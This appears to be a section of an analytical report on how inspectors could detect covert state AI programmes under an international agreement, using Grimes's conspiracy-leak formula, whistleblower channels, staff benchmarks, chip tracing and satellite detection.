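Critics found a mistake within days. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had applied a formula for a constant number of conspirators to groups that shrink as members die. In his graphs, the total chance of exposure rose and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

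Grimes accepted the point the same day, and his *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant group. An estimate for a covert programme would need the corrected formula, because turnover adds to the number of people who know. If a tenth of the 213 staff leave and are replaced each year, and former staff are as likely to talk as current ones, the chance of exposure within five years at p = 0.1% is 74% instead of 66%.

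The objections to the data are harder to answer. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the headcounts "complete guesswork" and noted that all three cases came from large American institutions. The data also include no secrets that were kept. In the journal's comments, Robbins argued that three examples were too few to give a general value of p. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled Grimes's paper, replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest and discussed its limits. Richard Tol, another commenter, answered that three observations were still too few to support any conclusion.

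Bauch's defence works for a faked moon landing, which would involve so many conspirators that even the lowest p implies exposure within a few years. It doesn't help with a team of 200, because the estimate for a group that small could be almost anything. Of the two main errors, leaving out secrets that were kept makes p too high, while counting people who didn't know the secret makes it too low. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

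Unlike the simple formula above, Grimes's formula caps the expected number of leaks at one per unit of time, so its results for huge groups depend on the unit. Working in years, he found that a conspiracy of 714,000 drug company employees would take 3.2 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used almost the same p but worked in weeks, and got 45 weeks for about 887,000 people. For teams of a few hundred, the two formulas agree to within a few percentage points.

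### What raises or lowers p

People on the same project don't decide independently whether to talk. They share managers, fears and grievances, so some programmes will have loyal staff and others unhappy staff. Suppose p is 0.01% in half of all programmes and 0.19% in the other half. The average p is still 0.1%, but the average chance of exposure over five years for a team of 1,000 falls from 99.3% to 70%, because most of the loyal teams keep their secret. A large team therefore gives an inspector less assurance of exposure than the formula implies.

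People also differ in how much they know. A lead researcher can describe the whole project, while a guard may know only that a building contains a lot of chips. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, energy suppliers, and finance and legal staff among those who could have information about an undeclared site. Some of them would not understand the project's purpose, so the formula leaves them out if N counts only people who do.

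Talking doesn't always lead to exposure. Frederic Whitehurst, who eventually exposed the FBI's forensic failures, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. So p is the chance that somebody talks multiplied by the chance that someone able to act hears and believes it. If only one report in four succeeds, a p of 0.1% becomes 0.025%, and the five-year chance for 100 people drops from 39% to 12%. A trusted reporting channel can raise p even if it makes nobody more willing to talk.

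Rewards for whistleblowers may also make exposure more likely. If they doubled p to 0.2%, the chance of exposure for a team of 100 would be 63%, while threats that halved p to 0.05% would reduce it to 22%. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation may produce no fine to share, so the member states would probably have to fund the rewards. Money can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm a report independently.

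Threats can backfire. Grimes thought that if conspirators got rid of one another, the group would panic and a leak would become more likely.

### Whether states keep secrets better than companies

A state can lower the chance that any one team member exposes the work in ways that a company can't. It can classify the work, imprison people who talk, stop staff from leaving the country and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary secure messaging does not protect people who work under video surveillance or on compromised computers. A company's employees can usually resign and join a competitor, and the company has to tell customers and investors something about its work.

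On the other hand, all three of Grimes's scandals were government secrets that insiders exposed. The National Security Agency requires its personnel to take polygraph tests, but a contractor, Edward Snowden, still exposed PRISM. Rival intelligence services also watch states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Governments themselves sometimes encourage reporting, as in 1973, when the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter.

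A state programme may also need to tell more people, such as ministers, budget officials and security officers. The advantage of a lower p disappears if N rises by the same factor as p falls. For example, a company with 120 insiders and p = 0.1% and a state with 400 insiders and p = 0.03% both have a 45% chance of exposure over five years.

The argument that states keep secrets better is strongest for a government that controls travel and communications, but none of Grimes's examples comes from such a government. The argument against this is better documented, but the documents come from one fairly open country and cover only secrets that were exposed. An inspector should not assume that a state's p is lower just because the state has more power to punish.

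### Interviews and whistleblower channels

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both as highly feasible and estimates that each would take less than a year to set up, while many technical methods would need years of research.

Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblowing channel could work under heavy surveillance. The state regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a whistleblower doesn't stand out. The inspectors ask only questions that both sides have agreed on, which protects trade secrets. Employees can also read the state's declarations about their work, on a screen that neither side's representatives can see, and report anything that looks wrong. Someone who knows nothing about a violation might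 still notice that the declared number of chips is false.

Interviews can also expose staff who lie, because they have to keep their stories consistent. If each interview had a 5% chance of exposing the lie, ten interviews would have a 40% chance and fifty would have a 92% chance. The 5% figure is invented for illustration. A state would coach its staff together, so extra interviews would help less than this calculation suggests.

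The greater difficulty is that the state chooses whom to send, and it won't send the staff of a site it has not declared. Inspectors would have to find those people another way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty. Under Article IX, governments would build relationships with researchers in areas close to the banned ones. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. Article X would protect people who report violations.

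*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment. This would be counterproductive if the home country ran the secret programme, because a whistleblower would not want its representative present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes neutral locations and guarantees of safety, which seems better.

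Monitoring researchers' employment could expose a programme even if nobody involved talks. Intelligence agencies could look for payments that suggest recruitment, or notice when a specialist stops publishing and takes an unexplained job. *How to Catch a GPU* surveyed eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Only two included this kind of monitoring, while five included whistleblower protections.

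False alarms are one reason for caution. Suppose 5% of researchers disappear from public view each year for innocent reasons, and a covert programme recruits 30 more. Inspectors tracking 5,000 researchers would have to explain 280 disappearances, and about one in nine would be a recruit. If they tracked all 70,000 or so people who attend the top AI conferences, fewer than one in a hundred disappearances would be a recruit. Watching a short list of people with rare skills is more practical, though it would miss a state that trained its own newcomers.

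### Staff numbers as a benchmark

A state might also present inspectors with only some of the employees, or with impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest looking people up in publications and on social media, testing whether they know what their job requires, and checking whether the declared number of employees is roughly normal for the role.

The published lists from state-backed programmes could provide a first version of that standard, but the ranges are wide.

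| Role | Smaller published team | Larger published team |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Falcon, 3 | Apertus, 12 |
| Training data | Falcon, 7 | Apertus, 25 |
| Computing infrastructure | A.X K2, 2 | Apertus, 16 |

A state with twelve pretraining engineers could declare three and move the other nine to a secret site, and its declared team would still match Falcon's. The benchmark can reveal only crude omissions, such as a declaration of thousands of chips with no maintenance staff or cloud supplier. It can also reveal when a team is suspiciously large. If a laboratory declares 60 people for work that normally takes 20, the other 40 may be doing something else.

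SK Telecom listed two infrastructure staff for a planned 512 chips, and the Swiss supercomputing centre had 15 people on the Apertus list for up to 4,096. Both come to just under four per thousand chips, but at that rate a covert cluster of 500,000 H100s would need about 1,900 infrastructure staff, more than four times the middle estimate for the entire programme. The similarity between the two rates is probably a coincidence, since the Swiss staff also served other users and SK Telecom seems to have left out its technicians.

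A useful standard would need a common counting rule, such as the one for biological defence facilities, and separate figures for different cluster sizes and years. Until one exists, inspectors would do better to compare each organisation's team with its own past teams. Most of LG's contributors and nearly all the Swiss computing centre's staff stayed on from one model to the next. If twenty such people disappeared from a declaration at once, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. This check would work poorly for university contributors because they change so often.

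### Chips, power and shrinking teams

Chips are easier to count than people because few companies make them. The July 2026 survey *How to Catch a GPU* covers 20.2 million chips, of which investigators can trace 15.7 million (78%) to an owner. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is or what it is doing. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiled these figures, had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A state could also run a secret project on chips that a known company openly owns. Tracing limits how many chips a state could hide completely, but inspectors still have to check the ones they know about.

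Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In its test sample, one automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because many other facilities also draw large, steady loads. For example, the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

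A state could try to hide its cluster from satellites by splitting it up, but the extra sites would need more staff, which would make a leak more likely. The assumed 500,000 H100s draw about 700 megawatts, so keeping every site to 10 megawatts would require 70 sites. Covering equipment and guard posts around the clock would take 20 people per site, or 1,400 in total instead of 140. If a fifth of them learned the purpose, as in the middle estimate, the number of people who knew it would grow from 213 to about 465, and the five-year chance of a leak at p = 0.1% would rise from 66% to 90%.

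If people have a 66% chance of exposing a programme and physical detection has an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one of them will expose it is 83%. The true figure may be higher, because inspectors can use a tip to decide which building to examine.

If AI agents reduced the number of people who knew about a programme from 213 to 161, the five-year chance of a leak would fall from 66% to 55%. With only 30 people who knew, it would be 14%. The chips would still need the same electricity and cooling however few engineers supervised them, so chip records and power use would remain signs of a large training run.

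Neither signal is much use against small-scale research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors cannot reliably find every cluster that small. A group of five researchers with p = 0.1% would have only a 2.5% chance of exposure in five years, and if AI systems did the research, there would be even fewer people to interview. The researchers would need far more chips to test their ideas in a large model, and physical detection would then become useful again.
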